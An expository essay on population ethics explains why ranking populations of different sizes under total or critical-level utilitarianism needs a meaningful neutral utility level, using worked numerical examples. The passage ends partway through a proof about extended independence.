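# Why comparing populations of different sizes requires a meaningful neutral utility level

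## Utility scales and the problem of ranking populations

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy and welfare economics that deals with outcomes in which different numbers of people live. Such outcomes arise whenever a decision affects who will be born, whether the decision is about a family-planning programme, a climate policy or having another child. Ranking these outcomes requires weighing how many people live against how well they live. Many proposed rules give each life a number and then add or average the numbers.

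Sums and averages of utilities are informative only if the utilities are measured on a meaningful scale. When the same people exist in every outcome, utilitarians can rank the outcomes from only who gains, who loses and by how much. When the outcomes differ in population size, some of the best-known rules also need a fixed point on the scale, usually the level of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

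Suppose a government can open a valley for settlement in one of two ways. Under plan A, three people will live there, all very well. Under plan B, six people will live there, with decent but clearly less good lives. Neither plan affects anyone else. Two observers could agree on how all these lives would go and still disagree about which plan is better, because one cares about how well off people are and the other about how much good living there is in total.

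### What the numbers stand for

Utility here means a number that represents how good a person's whole life is for that person. In their survey *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) take a broad view of what makes a life good, including enjoyment, freedom from pain, health, length of life, autonomy, understanding, accomplishment and good relationships. In introductory economics courses, by contrast, utility often describes what a person prefers or would choose. People can prefer something that is worse for them because they are irrational, altruistic or ignorant, and in those cases Blackorby and colleagues base utility on what is good for the person.

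Utility covers a whole life, so a bad year counts only by lowering that life's utility. Likewise, an outcome is a complete history of the world and includes everyone who ever lives, even people who died long before the decision.

The rules at issue are welfarist, which means they rank outcomes only by people's utilities. Someone who thinks that liberty or desert matters in its own right can still use these rules. Nebel (2021) points out in *Utils and Shmutils* that welfare matters even if other things matter too, so one can read a welfarist ranking as a ranking of outcomes with respect to welfare alone.

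Nearly all the rules in this literature satisfy two further conditions, strong Pareto and anonymity. Strong Pareto applies to outcomes with the same people. One outcome is better than another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off, and the two are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. Under anonymity, a condition of impartiality, it makes no difference who has which utility, so an outcome in which Ann has 8 and Bob has 5 is exactly as good as one in which Ann has 5 and Bob has 8.

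### One set of facts, many numbers

Water at 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius is at 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. Some comparisons hold on both scales. Water at 20°C is warmer than water at 10°C, and the difference between 10°C and 20°C is the same as the difference between 20°C and 30°C (18 Fahrenheit degrees each time). Ratios differ between the scales, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. The claim that water at 20°C is "twice as hot" as water at 10°C therefore depends on the choice of scale and is not a fact about the water.

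In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) compares well-being with mass, which can be measured in kilograms or grams. For any list of utilities that represents how well people fare, infinitely many other lists represent it just as well. A ranking of outcomes should not depend on an arbitrary choice among these lists.

Economists call this requirement information invariance. Converting the utilities to another scale that carries the same information must not change the ranking. A utility profile records every person's utility in every outcome, and a rule satisfies information invariance if it ranks the outcomes the same way for any two profiles that carry the same information. In the earlier essay, Nebel compares a rule that fails this test to a runner who will run a certain distance when it is given in miles but refuses when the same distance is given in kilometres.

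The less information the numbers carry, the more rules the requirement excludes, because more rewritings are harmless and fewer rules give the same answer under all of them. The useful cases lie between two extremes. At one extreme, each person's numbers record only which outcomes are better for that person, with no way to compare one person with another. Anyone may then change Ann's numbers without touching Bob's, so long as Ann's outcomes stay in the same order. The only rules that give the same answer under all such changes and also satisfy strong Pareto are serial dictatorships. Under such a rule, one person's well-being settles every comparison except those in which that person fares equally well either way, a second person's well-being settles those, and so on. This violates anonymity. At the other extreme, every digit is meaningful, so no rewriting is harmless and the requirement rules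 out nothing. But then there would have to be a natural unit of well-being, which Nebel finds absurd.

### Three classes of comparability

A class of comparability is defined by the ways utility numbers can be transformed without changing what they represent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry, a statement about utilities is meaningful within a class if no permitted transformation affects whether it is true.

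For example, Ann has utility 2 in outcome y and 6 in outcome x, and Bob has 7 in y and 5 in x. Moving from y to x raises Ann's utility by 4 units and lowers Bob's by 2.

**Unit comparability** permits anyone to rewrite each person's utility $u_i$ as

$$a_i + b\,u_i,$$

where $b$ is positive and the same for everyone, while the constant $a_i$ may differ from person to person. Let $b$ be 1, add 10 to Ann's numbers and leave Bob's alone. Ann now goes from 12 to 16 and Bob still goes from 7 to 5. "Ann gains more from the move than Bob loses" was true before and is true now, and it stays true under every rewriting of this form. "Ann is worse off than Bob in y" was true when Ann's number was 2 and is false now that it is 12, so under unit comparability it is not meaningful.

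This is enough information for utilitarianism as long as the same people exist in both outcomes. The sum of utilities is 9 in y and 11 in x on the original numbers, and 19 in y and 21 in x on the new ones, so x is better either way. It is not enough for maximin, the rule that ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person fares. On the original numbers, the lowest utility is 2 in y and 5 in x, so x is better. On the new numbers, it is 7 in y and 5 in x, so y is better. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, describe utilitarianism as presupposing comparisons of gains and losses between people, and maximin as presupposing comparisons of levels.

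**Full comparability** permits only rewritings of the form

$$a + b\,u_i,$$

with the same $a$ and the same positive $b$ for everybody. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way, since one formula converts every reading. Nobody can now shift Ann's numbers without shifting Bob's equally, so "Ann is worse off than Bob in y" becomes meaningful, and so does any comparison of gains and losses. "Bob's utility in x is above zero" is still not meaningful. Subtract 6 from every number and Bob's 5 becomes −1, though nothing about Bob's life has changed. Zero on such a scale is a mark that somebody chose, like the freezing point of water.

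**Ratio-scale comparability** permits a change of unit and nothing more:

$$b\,u_i,$$

again with one positive $b$ for all. Grams and kilograms are related like this. Zero stays where it is under every permitted rewriting, so it can carry meaning, and whether a person's utility lies above or below it is a matter of fact. Ratios become meaningful as well: "Bob's utility in y is three and a half times Ann's" holds in any unit. "Bob is 5 units better off than Ann in y" does not, because doubling all the numbers makes the gap 10.

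Each of these classes permits fewer rewritings than the one before it, so a rule that passes the test under unit comparability also passes under the other two. The converse is false, since maximin passes under the other two but not under unit comparability.

### Total, average and critical-level utilitarianism

Now let zero stand for a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and suppose that the people in plan A would each have a utility of 8 and those in plan B a utility of 5. For a population of $n$ people with utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$, total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by

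$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i,$$

average utilitarianism by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i,$$

and critical-level utilitarianism by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed number, the critical level. Total utilitarianism is the special case in which $\alpha$ is zero.

| Principle | Plan A (three people at 8) | Plan B (six people at 5) | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 24 | 30 | B |
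| Average | 8 | 5 | A |
| Critical-level, α = 1 | 21 | 24 | B |
| Critical-level, α = 3 | 15 | 12 | A |

If both plans had the same number of people, the principles would rank them the same way, because dividing both sums by the same $n$, or subtracting the same $n\alpha$ from both, doesn't change which is larger. The rankings can differ only when the plans have different numbers of people, and the critical-level utilitarian ranking then depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 2$, the two plans tie at 18.

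Average utilitarianism favours the better-off population without requiring anyone to pick a critical level, so it may seem cautious. But it counts adding a person as an improvement whenever the newcomer's utility is above the existing average, even if the newcomer's life is bad. Blackorby and colleagues count this against the principle. If two people are at −10 and a third is added at −4 without affecting them, the average rises from −10 to −8. The principle therefore ranks the outcome as better, although the third person's life is not worth living.

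### The neutral level and the critical level

The neutral level is the utility above which a life, taken as a whole, is worth living for the person who lives it, and below which it is not. The critical level is the utility at which adding a person, with everyone else unaffected, makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Someone who knew exactly how good a life is for the person living it would still have to decide whether adding that life makes the outcome better.

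Total utilitarianism sets the neutral level, above which a life is good for the person living it, equal to the critical level $\alpha$, above which adding that life improves the outcome. This makes the two levels easy to confuse, but they differ when $\alpha = 3$. Adding a person with a utility of 2, while leaving everyone else's utility unchanged, then makes the outcome worse by 1, even though the new life is good for that person.

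Differing conventions about zero add to the confusion. Most writers in population ethics assign zero to a neutral life, as the valley example does. Blackorby and colleagues note that Peter Hammond and Partha Dasgupta instead assign zero to the critical level. Because both place the critical level above neutrality, a neutral life gets a negative number in their work. The two conventions describe the same sort of view, so anyone using a formula to rank populations needs to specify which level zero represents.

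The main reason to set the critical level above neutrality, even though adding some good lives then makes things worse, is to avoid what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Total utilitarianism implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, some larger population is better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. For example, a million people at utility 100 have a total of 100 million, while two billion people at 0.1 have 200 million. With a critical level of $\alpha = 3$, each life at 0.1 counts as −2.9, so no number of them can outweigh the million excellent lives. Blackorby and colleagues find the repugnant conclusion ethically unacceptable and recommend a critical level above neutrality for that reason.

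A positive critical level conflicts with the Pareto plus principle, which holds that adding a person whose life is above neutrality, with no effect on anyone else, always makes an outcome better. It can also rank a population of miserable people above one whose members all have lives worth living. With $\alpha = 3$, one person at −10 contributes −13, while seven people at 1 contribute −14, so the single miserable life is the better outcome. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and some think it at least as bad as the repugnant one. Several impossibility theorems show that the conflict between avoiding the repugnant conclusion and accepting Pareto plus extends well beyond utilitarian theories.

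### How the question arose

The study of what utility numbers must mean grew out of a 1951 result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. He showed that no method of combining individual rankings of alternatives into one social ranking can work for every possible combination of individual rankings, respect unanimity, compare any two alternatives without regard to the others, and have no dictator. Individual rankings don't show how much better one alternative is for a person than another, or how well off one person is compared with someone else, and many economists came to see this lack of information as the source of the problem. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information the most promising way to avoid Arrow's result.

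Amartya Sen made that way out possible by replacing each person's ranking with a utility function. According to Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, nearly all the attention until then had gone to two extreme cases, in which individual welfares are either fully comparable or not comparable at all. The paper treated aggregation systematically, including the cases between these extremes. In *On Weights and Measures*, Sen (1977) argued that conditions which look like moral principles often also limit what information can be used, and examined utilitarianism, John Rawls's theory of justice and theories of rights on that basis. Morreau and Weymark credit Sen, Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts with the method of defining each kind of comparability by how it permits utility numbers to be rewritten. They trace the underlying idea to the theory of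 measurement, where psychologists and mathematicians had already sorted scales into types.

All this work took the population as given. Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, applied the same axiomatic tools to outcomes with different numbers of people and arrived at a class of rules they called critical-level generalized utilitarianism. "Generalized" means that a rule in the class may transform each utility before adding, for example to give more weight to gains for people who are badly off. Critical-level utilitarianism is the case with no such weighting.

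In *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) asked how much information utilities must carry before they can be used to rank populations of different sizes. They extended Sen's classification to cover these comparisons and found that avoiding impossibility takes more information about utilities than when the population is fixed. They proposed to supply it through norms, which assign the same utility number for everyone to a particular kind of life, such as a neutral one.

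## Why comparing gains and losses is not enough when the population changes

Rules that use only gains and losses are hard to apply when a decision changes who exists, because a person who lives in only one of the outcomes neither gains nor loses anything between the two. Ranking such outcomes impartially requires comparing how well off different people are. If the number of people also changes, total and critical-level utilitarianism require more than these comparisons.

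### Why personal constants cancel when the population is fixed

Suppose that the same $n$ people exist in outcomes x and y, and that person $i$ has utility $u_i$ in x and $v_i$ in y. Utilitarianism ranks x above y when the sum of the differences $u_i - v_i$ is positive. Under unit comparability, anyone may rewrite each $u_i$ as $a_i + b\,u_i$ and each $v_i$ as $a_i + b\,v_i$. The constant $a_i$ belongs to the person and not to the outcome, so it enters both totals and cancels:

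$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i + b\,u_i) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i + b\,v_i) = b \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - v_i).$$

Since $b$ is positive, the difference between the totals keeps its sign. In the following case $b$ is 2, and the personal constants are 10 for Ann, −20 for Bob and 100 for Cat.

| | x | y | Gain from y to x | x, rewritten | y, rewritten | Gain, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 4 | +1 | 20 | 18 | +2 |
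| Bob | 3 | 7 | −4 | −14 | −6 | −8 |
| Cat | 6 | 1 | +5 | 112 | 102 | +10 |
| Total | 14 | 12 | +2 | 118 | 114 | +4 |

Outcome x has the larger total either way, and the margin has simply doubled.

The constants cancel only because utilitarianism adds untransformed utilities. Suppose a rule instead adds their square roots, to favour people who are badly off. Ann and Bob have utilities of 4 and 9 in outcome y, and 1 and 16 in outcome x. The square roots sum to 5 in both outcomes, so the outcomes tie. If we add 5 to Ann's utilities, they become 9 in y and 6 in x. The sum is now 6 in y and about 6.45 in x, so x ranks higher, although nobody's gain or loss has changed. Blackorby and colleagues prove that such a rule satisfies information invariance only if the transformed utilities (here, the square roots) are themselves unit-comparable. They find this hard to justify for any nontrivial transformation,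 and they count not needing to do so as an important advantage of plain utilitarianism.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that, given anonymity and strong Pareto, utilitarianism is the only rule whose ranking of outcomes stays the same under every change to the utility numbers that unit comparability permits. A two-person case shows how the proof works. The utilities (7, 2) and (5, 4) both sum to 9. Unit comparability lets us subtract 5 from the first person's utility in both outcomes and 2 from the second person's, which leaves (2, 0) and (0, 2). These are equally good by anonymity, so the original outcomes must be equally good too. With more people, the proof repeatedly sorts each outcome's utilities, as anonymity allows, and subtracts until only zeros remain. If the totals differ, we can construct a third outcome by lowering everyone's utility equally in the outcome with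 the larger total until its total matches the smaller one. This third outcome is exactly as good as the one with the smaller total and, by Pareto, worse than the one with the larger total, so the outcome with the larger total is better.

In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel objects to using anonymity here. If nobody can compare Ann's level of well-being with Bob's, there is no such thing as giving Ann the level that Bob had, so replacing (2, 0) with (0, 2) swaps only their numbers. One could instead apply anonymity to gains and losses, so that it makes no difference who gains 3 and who loses 2. But Nebel shows that this version and strong Pareto together yield utilitarianism without any invariance condition, so the argument starts from a premise nearly the same as its conclusion. The objection weakens the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism but doesn't affect the algebra above, and Nebel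 agrees that utilitarianism makes sense when people can compare only gains and losses.

The philosopher John Broome has argued that utilities on such scales add up to a total amount of well-being, because every permitted scale gives the same ranking by sums. Nebel replies in *The Sum of Well-Being* that ranking people by the logarithm of their height also gives the same order in inches as in metres, but that this does not show that a height has a logarithm. For a fixed population, the ranking of two outcomes by sums reflects the sum of people's gains and losses between them. Whether there is a total over and above those gains and losses matters only when the outcomes differ in population size.

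Economists are still working out where a common unit of utility could come from. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, take it from a standard outside anyone's preferences, such as a good that raises everybody's utility by one with each extra unit. This leaves a separate additive constant undetermined for each person, but these constants don't affect the utilitarian ranking. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, set each person's worst alternative to 0 and best to 1. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, derives the weight on each person from people's concern for one another. All three papers take the set of people as given.

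### Ann or Bob

Present choices affect who will exist in the future and how many people there will be. If a couple waits to have a child, they will have a different child from the one they would have had this year. Suppose outcome x contains only Ann, with a utility of 5, and outcome y contains only Bob, with a utility of 3. Total utilitarianism ranks x above y.

Adding 4 to Bob's utility in every outcome in which he exists moves his zero and leaves Ann's utilities unchanged. Bob then has 7 in y and Ann still has 5 in x, so total utilitarianism now ranks y above x. Under unit comparability, the old and new numbers describe the same facts. Every gain and loss that Bob could experience is as large as before, and his life in y has not changed. The ranking also reverses under critical-level utilitarianism. With a critical level of 2, x scores 3 on both sets of numbers, while y scores 1 on the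 original numbers and 5 on the new ones.

The constants that cancelled before no longer do, because Ann's constant enters only the total for x and Bob's enters only the total for y. If the outcomes have some people in common, the constants of those people still cancel, and the difference between the totals becomes

$$b\left(\sum_{\text{in x}} u_i - \sum_{\text{in y}} v_i\right) + \sum_{\text{only in x}} a_i - \sum_{\text{only in y}} a_i.$$

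We can choose the remaining constants freely, so for any two outcomes x and y that contain different people, some choices make the total for x larger and others make the total for y larger.

Other rules fail too. Blackorby and colleagues state that, once the population can vary, no rule can satisfy anonymity and weak Pareto without comparisons of levels. (Weak Pareto says only that an outcome is better if everyone in it is better off.) Anonymity here covers outcomes with different people, so the ranking depends on which utilities occur and not on whose they are. The case of Ann and Bob is enough to derive the result:

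1. By anonymity, Bob alone at 3 is exactly as good as Ann alone at 3.
2. By Pareto, Ann alone at 5 is better than Ann alone at 3. So x, with Ann at 5, is better than y, with Bob at 3.
3. Add 4 to Bob's utilities. By anonymity, Bob alone at 7 is exactly as good as Ann alone at 7, which by Pareto is better than Ann alone at 5. So y is better than x.
4. Under unit comparability the two sets of numbers carry the same information, so information invariance requires the same ranking for both. This contradicts steps 2 and 3.

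The outcomes in which Ann lives alone at utility 3 or 7 do not have to be real options. The rules in this literature apply to every possible assignment of utilities, and they compare two outcomes using only the utilities in those outcomes.

Both outcomes contain one person, so the contradiction does not come from a difference in population size. It also does not depend on whether a rule adds utilities, averages them or takes the lowest, because all three give the same number when there is only one person. Knowing the exact size of a unit of utility would not remove the contradiction either, since the rewriting changed only Bob's zero.

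Someone who wants to keep unit comparability could give up anonymity. For example, a rule could always rank Ann's existence above Bob's, however their lives go, and use sums whenever the same people exist in both outcomes. It would satisfy Pareto and give the same ranking under every permitted rewriting of the utilities, but it would arbitrarily favour Ann. Another option is to rank outcomes only when they contain the same people. That rule would give no answer about any policy that affects who is born, which is the kind of decision population ethics is about.

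Nebel's objection to anonymity also applies here. Step 1 treats Bob's 3 and Ann's 3 as equal well-being, although under unit comparability there is no fact about whether they are. Restating anonymity in terms of gains and losses removes the contradiction, but it also removes any basis for ranking x against y, because Ann has no utility in y to subtract from her utility in x, and Bob has none in x. Nebel points out that the gains-and-losses form of utilitarianism requires each person to have a level of well-being in both outcomes. So gains and losses alone do not yield an impartial ranking of the two outcomes under either version of anonymity.

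### Comparable levels with an arbitrary zero

Full comparability solves the problem of Ann and Bob. Adding 4 to Bob's utilities now requires adding 4 to Ann's, which gives Ann 9 and Bob 7, so x still ranks higher. The same holds for any two populations of equal size $n$, even if they share no members, because adding a constant $a$ to everyone's utility raises both totals by $n a$.

When populations differ in size, adding the same amount to everyone's utility can change which one total utilitarianism favours. Suppose one outcome contains two people, each at 5, and the other contains three people, each at 3. The totals are 10 and 9, so total utilitarianism favours the smaller population. If we add 2 to everyone's utility, as full comparability permits, the totals become 14 and 15, and total utilitarianism favours the larger population.

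| Added to every utility | Two people | Three people | Totals | Greater total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 6 and 3 | Two people |
| 0 | 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 10 and 9 | Two people |
| 1 | 6, 6 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 and 12 | Tie |
| 2 | 7, 7 | 5, 5, 5 | 14 and 15 | Three people |
| 10 | 15, 15 | 13, 13, 13 | 30 and 39 | Three people |

In every row the people in the smaller population are better off than those in the larger one by the same 2 units. The larger population catches up because it collects the added amount three times and the smaller one collects it only twice. In general, a common shift of $a$ adds $n a$ to the total of $n$ people and $m a$ to the total of $m$ people, so the first total minus the second changes by

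$$a(n - m).$$

With equal numbers of people this is zero. With unequal numbers it can be as large as one likes, in either direction, since $a$ can be any number. A large enough upward shift gives the larger population the greater total even if its members' lives are dreadful, and a large enough downward shift gives the smaller population the greater total even if everyone in the larger one is thriving. Total utilitarianism therefore violates information invariance for every pair of outcomes with different population sizes, and not only for close calls like this one. (Average utilitarianism is immune, since a common shift moves every average equally.)

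Temperatures show the same reversal. The Celsius readings of two rooms at 5°C sum to 10, and those of three rooms at 3°C sum to 9. In Fahrenheit, the rooms are at 41 and 37.4 degrees, and the sums are 82 and 112.2. Neither scale gives the true total, because several rooms have no total temperature. Nebel observes that a sum of Celsius readings still represents the sum of the differences from the freezing point of water. Likewise, the two people's total utility of 10 is the sum of their distances above whatever level is labeled zero. A total utilitarian cares about this sum if zero marks a neutral life, but has no reason to care about it if the choice of zero is arbitrary.

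The difficulty arises even when one person is added and nobody else is affected. Suppose Ann has a utility of 5, and we ask whether it would be better if Bob also existed, with a utility of 1. His existence raises the total from 5 to 6. If we subtract 3 from every utility, Ann has 2 and Bob has −2, so his existence lowers the total from 2 to 0. To know whether an extra person raises the total, we need to know whether that person's well-being is positive or negative, and a scale with an arbitrary zero doesn't contain that information.

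A critical level that is only a number does not give critical-level utilitarianism a fixed point. With the critical level at 2, the two people at 5 score 3 each, or 6 in all, and the three people at 3 score 1 each, or 3 in all. If we add 10 to every utility and keep the critical level at 2, the smaller population scores 13 per person, or 26 in all, and the larger one scores 11 per person, or 33 in all, so the ranking reverses. Subtracting the same number from each utility before and after the shift does not offset the shift, so the difference in total scores still changes by $a(n - m)$. One could reply that the critical level should also move to 12, but then it stands for a particular level of well-being, not a fixed number.

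### The switching level

The ranking of two populations of different sizes under total utilitarianism depends on where the neutral level lies, and it is possible to calculate exactly how. Let $n$ people have an average utility of $u$ in the smaller population, and let $m$ people have an average utility of $v$ in the larger one. Let $N$ be the number that the scale assigns to a neutral life. Measured from the neutral level, the totals are $n(u - N)$ and $m(v - N)$. The larger population has the greater total when

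$$m(v - N) > n(u - N).$$

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in $N$ gives

$$m v - n u > (m - n)N.$$

Since $m$ is greater than $n$, one can divide both sides by $m - n$ without reversing the inequality. The larger population therefore has the greater total exactly when $N$ is below

$$N^* = \frac{m v - n u}{m - n}.$$

The switching level $N^*$ is the neutral level at which the two populations have equal totals. If the neutral level is higher than $N^*$, the smaller population has the greater total. For two people at 5 and three people at 3, the switching level is $(9 - 10)/1 = -1$. With the neutral level at −1, the two people are each 6 units above it and the three people are each 4 units above it, so both totals are 12.

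Redistributing the utility in the larger population without changing its total helps explain the formula. Three people at 3 have the same total as two people at 5 and one at −1. The two people at 5 are as well off as the members of the smaller population, so the comparison depends only on whether adding a third person at −1 raises the total, which it does if a life at −1 is better than neutral. In general, $N^*$ is the average utility left for the $m - n$ extra people after the other $n$ each receive the smaller population's average.

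The valley example compares three people at 8 with six people at 5. The larger total, 30, is enough to put three people at 8 and three at 2, so the switching level is 2. Critical-level utilitarianism also ranks the two plans equally when the critical level is 2. The formula is the same for both principles, except that the critical level replaces the neutral level.

| Smaller population | Larger population | Switching level |
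|---|---|---|
| 2 people at 5 | 3 people at 3 | −1 |
| 3 people at 8 | 6 people at 5 | 2 |
| 2 people at 5 | 3 people at 5 | 5 |
| 2 people at 3 | 3 people at 5 | 9 |
| 1 million people at 100 | 2 billion people at 0.1 | about 0.05 |

In the third row the averages are equal, and the larger population has the greater total if a life at 5 is above neutral. In the fourth row the larger population also has the higher average, and the switching level is above everyone's utility. The larger population can therefore have the greater total even if every life in both populations is bad. If the neutral level were 6, for example, the three people in the larger population would each be 1 unit below it, for a total of −3, while the two people in the smaller population would each be 3 units below it, for a total of −6.

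The last row uses the numbers that illustrated the repugnant conclusion. With neutrality at zero, the huge population wins by 200 million to 100 million. If a neutral life were at 0.06, each of the two billion people would be only 0.04 above it, for a total of 80 million, while the total of the million excellent lives would hardly change, at 99.94 million. A difference of 0.06, on a scale where excellent lives are at 100, reverses the ranking. Rewriting the formula shows why:

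$$N^* = v - \frac{n(u - v)}{m - n}.$$

When the smaller population is better off on average, the switching level lies below the average of the larger one and approaches that average as $m$ grows. So if the larger population is very large and its members have lives barely worth living, the switching level is close to the level of those lives. Whether that population has the greater total then depends on whether those lives really are above the neutral level, and by how much.

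If every utility changes from $u$ to $a + b\,u$, the switching level changes from $N^*$ to $a + b\,N^*$, so it still represents the same level of well-being. In the first example, adding 2 to everyone's utility moves the switching level from −1 to 1. The number for a neutral life also rises by 2, and a neutral life stays on the same side of the switching level on every permitted scale. Anyone who can compare levels and differences between people can calculate $N^*$ and tell whether a given life is better or worse than a life at that level. To tell which population has the greater total, they also need to know which lives are neutral.

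## What comparable levels allow without a fixed zero

Some rules can compare populations of different sizes even if zero is arbitrary. Average utilitarianism can, because adding the same amount to everyone's utility doesn't change its ranking. Maximin can too, as can a rule that always ranks the larger population higher and compares total utility only when the sizes are equal.

In their 1999 article on information invariance, Blackorby and colleagues combined full comparability with standard ethical conditions. They proved that average utilitarianism is the only rule left if people who are equally well off in two outcomes must not influence the ranking of populations of the same size. They also proved that no rule is left if such people must not influence the ranking of populations of different sizes either.

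### The ethical conditions

The conditions include strong Pareto and anonymity. Strong Pareto rules out maximin, because under maximin a gain to anyone other than the worst-off person makes no difference.

Continuity requires that rankings change gradually as utilities change. It rules out leximin, the version of maximin that breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on. Without continuity, the other conditions still leave only three kinds of rule for a fixed number of people, as Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved, according to the survey by Blackorby and colleagues: leximin, its mirror image that starts from the best-off person, and rules that agree with utilitarianism whenever total utilities differ.

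Same-number independence requires that when two outcomes have the same population, people who are equally well off in both do not affect the ranking. Consider a rule for three people that multiplies the lowest utility by 5, the middle one by 3 and the highest by 1, and adds the results. Ann and Bob have utilities of 12 and 4 in outcome x, and 8 and 6 in outcome y. Cat has the same utility in both. If Cat's utility is 0, y ranks above x, with a score of 26 against 24. If it is 20, x ranks above y, with a score of 76 against 74. The rule violates the condition because the ranking depends on Cat's utility.

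The remaining condition, expansion equivalence, links populations of different sizes. It requires every population to have a critical level, a utility level at which adding a person leaves the value of the outcome unchanged. Strong Pareto ensures that each population has only one. If adding a person at 3 and adding the same person at 4 both left the value unchanged, the two enlarged populations would be equally good, but strong Pareto ranks the second higher because that person is better off and no one is worse off. Expansion equivalence excludes the rule that always ranks the larger population higher, under which adding any number of lives of torment would be an improvement.

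Expansion equivalence allows the critical level to vary from one population to another. Under average utilitarianism, for example, the critical level is the average utility of the existing people.

### Why only the average rule remains

For populations of the same size, these conditions lead to ordinary utilitarianism. The economist Eric Maskin proved this in 1978 for three or more people. Continuity, anonymity, strong Pareto and same-number independence imply that the rule applies the same increasing transformation to each utility and adds up the results. Full comparability then restricts the transformation. If adding any constant to every utility must leave the ranking unchanged, the transformation has to be linear or exponential.

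Exponential transformations are ruled out if the ranking must not depend on the unit of utility. Suppose a rule gives a person with utility $u$ a score of $-2^{-u}$, which favours people who are badly off. Two people at 0 and 3 have a total score of −1.125, and two people at 1 have a total of −1, so the equal outcome is better. With a unit ten times as large, the same lives have utilities of 0 and 0.3 in one outcome and 0.1 and 0.1 in the other, and the totals are about −1.81 and −1.87. The unequal outcome is now better, although nobody's life has changed. This leaves only linear transformations, and ranking by a sum of linearly transformed utilities is the same as ranking by the plain sum.

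To compare populations of different sizes, start with one in which everyone has a utility of 5, and suppose that its critical level is 2. Full comparability permits us to double every distance from 5 by rewriting each utility $u$ as $2u - 5$. The existing people keep the number 5, while a life at 2 gets the number −1. By information invariance, adding someone at −1 must therefore leave the value unchanged as well. But strong Pareto forbids two critical levels for one population. A critical level above 5 leads to the same contradiction. In general, if everyone is at level $e$, the critical level $c$ must satisfy

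$$c = e + b(c - e)$$

for every positive $b$, and only $c = e$ does.

Shifting the scale alone would not establish this. A rule could always place the critical level 1 unit below the level that everyone shares, and adding a constant to every utility would preserve that distance. But if the unit is arbitrary, stretching the scale changes how much well-being 1 unit represents.

The average rule now follows. Compare three people at 2, 5 and 8 with six people whose average utility is 4.

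1. By same-number utilitarianism, the three people are exactly as good as three people at 5, and the six are exactly as good as six people at 4.
2. The critical level of a population at 5 is 5, so adding a fourth, fifth and sixth person at 5 leaves the value unchanged. Three people at 5 are therefore exactly as good as six people at 5.
3. By strong Pareto, six people at 5 are better than six people at 4.

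The population with the higher average is better, and the same steps work for any other numbers. Since Maskin's theorem applies only to three or more people, this argument does not determine how to combine the utilities of only two. Nebel derives the average rule from the same assumptions, Maskin's conditions and expansion equivalence, and describes the average without mentioning zero, as the level from which people's distances above and below cancel out. For people at 2, 5 and 8, the average is 5, and their distances from it are −3, 0 and 3.

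### People long dead

Same-number independence applies only when the population is the same in both outcomes. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, adapt an example of Parfit's to show what can happen when the populations differ. A single parent has a disabled child, whose lifetime utility will be 0 without extra resources. In outcome x, the parent spends these resources on the child, who has a utility of 5. In outcome y, the parent has a second child and spends the resources on that child, who has a utility of 6, while the first child stays at 0. The parent's utility is 6 in both outcomes. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who died long ago and is equally well off in both.

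| Euclid's utility | Average in x | Average in y | Better under the average rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 | x |
| −10 | 0.33 | 0.5 | y |
| Euclid left out | 5.5 | 4 | x |

Under average utilitarianism, the parent would need to know how Euclid's life went. Under total utilitarianism, y is better by 1 whatever Euclid's utility is, and even if he never existed. Many people would disagree with that ranking, but it depends only on the people whose lives are at stake. Under critical-level utilitarianism, Euclid's utility doesn't matter either, and x is better if the critical level is above 1.

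Under extended independence, if some people are equally well off in two outcomes, neither their utilities nor their existence may affect any rule's ranking of those outcomes, even when the outcomes differ in population size. Blackorby and colleagues support the condition with another case, in which a group of people leaves Earth, settles on a distant planet and permanently loses contact. When the colonists face a decision that affects only the colony, extended independence allows them to ignore how many people live on Earth and how well off they are. The condition is also practical, because information about the long dead and unaffected people in the far future is very hard to obtain.

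One could agree that Euclid is irrelevant and still think that some unaffected people matter. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) gives the example of an egalitarian who objects to inequality only between people who are related in certain ways, such as by belonging to the same political community. This egalitarian can say that whether it would be good to have a child depends partly on the well-being of the child's future neighbours, but not on that of ancient Egyptians.

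A welfarist cannot hold that position. For a fixed population, Blackorby and colleagues prove that if the utilities of the dead are irrelevant and strong Pareto holds, the utilities of all unaffected people are irrelevant. Because strong Pareto takes no account of when people live, the value of either outcome would be the same if an unaffected neighbour had instead lived and died in antiquity with the same lifetime utility. She would then be one of the dead, whose utilities are irrelevant. The egalitarian can resist the argument only by holding that something besides utilities matters, namely who is related to whom.

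### Why extended independence leaves no rule

Extended independence includes same-number independence, so the first result leaves only average utilitarianism, which the Euclid case rules out. A direct proof needs fewer assumptions.

1. Suppose that Ann exists at 5, and that adding Bob at 2 leaves the value unchanged.
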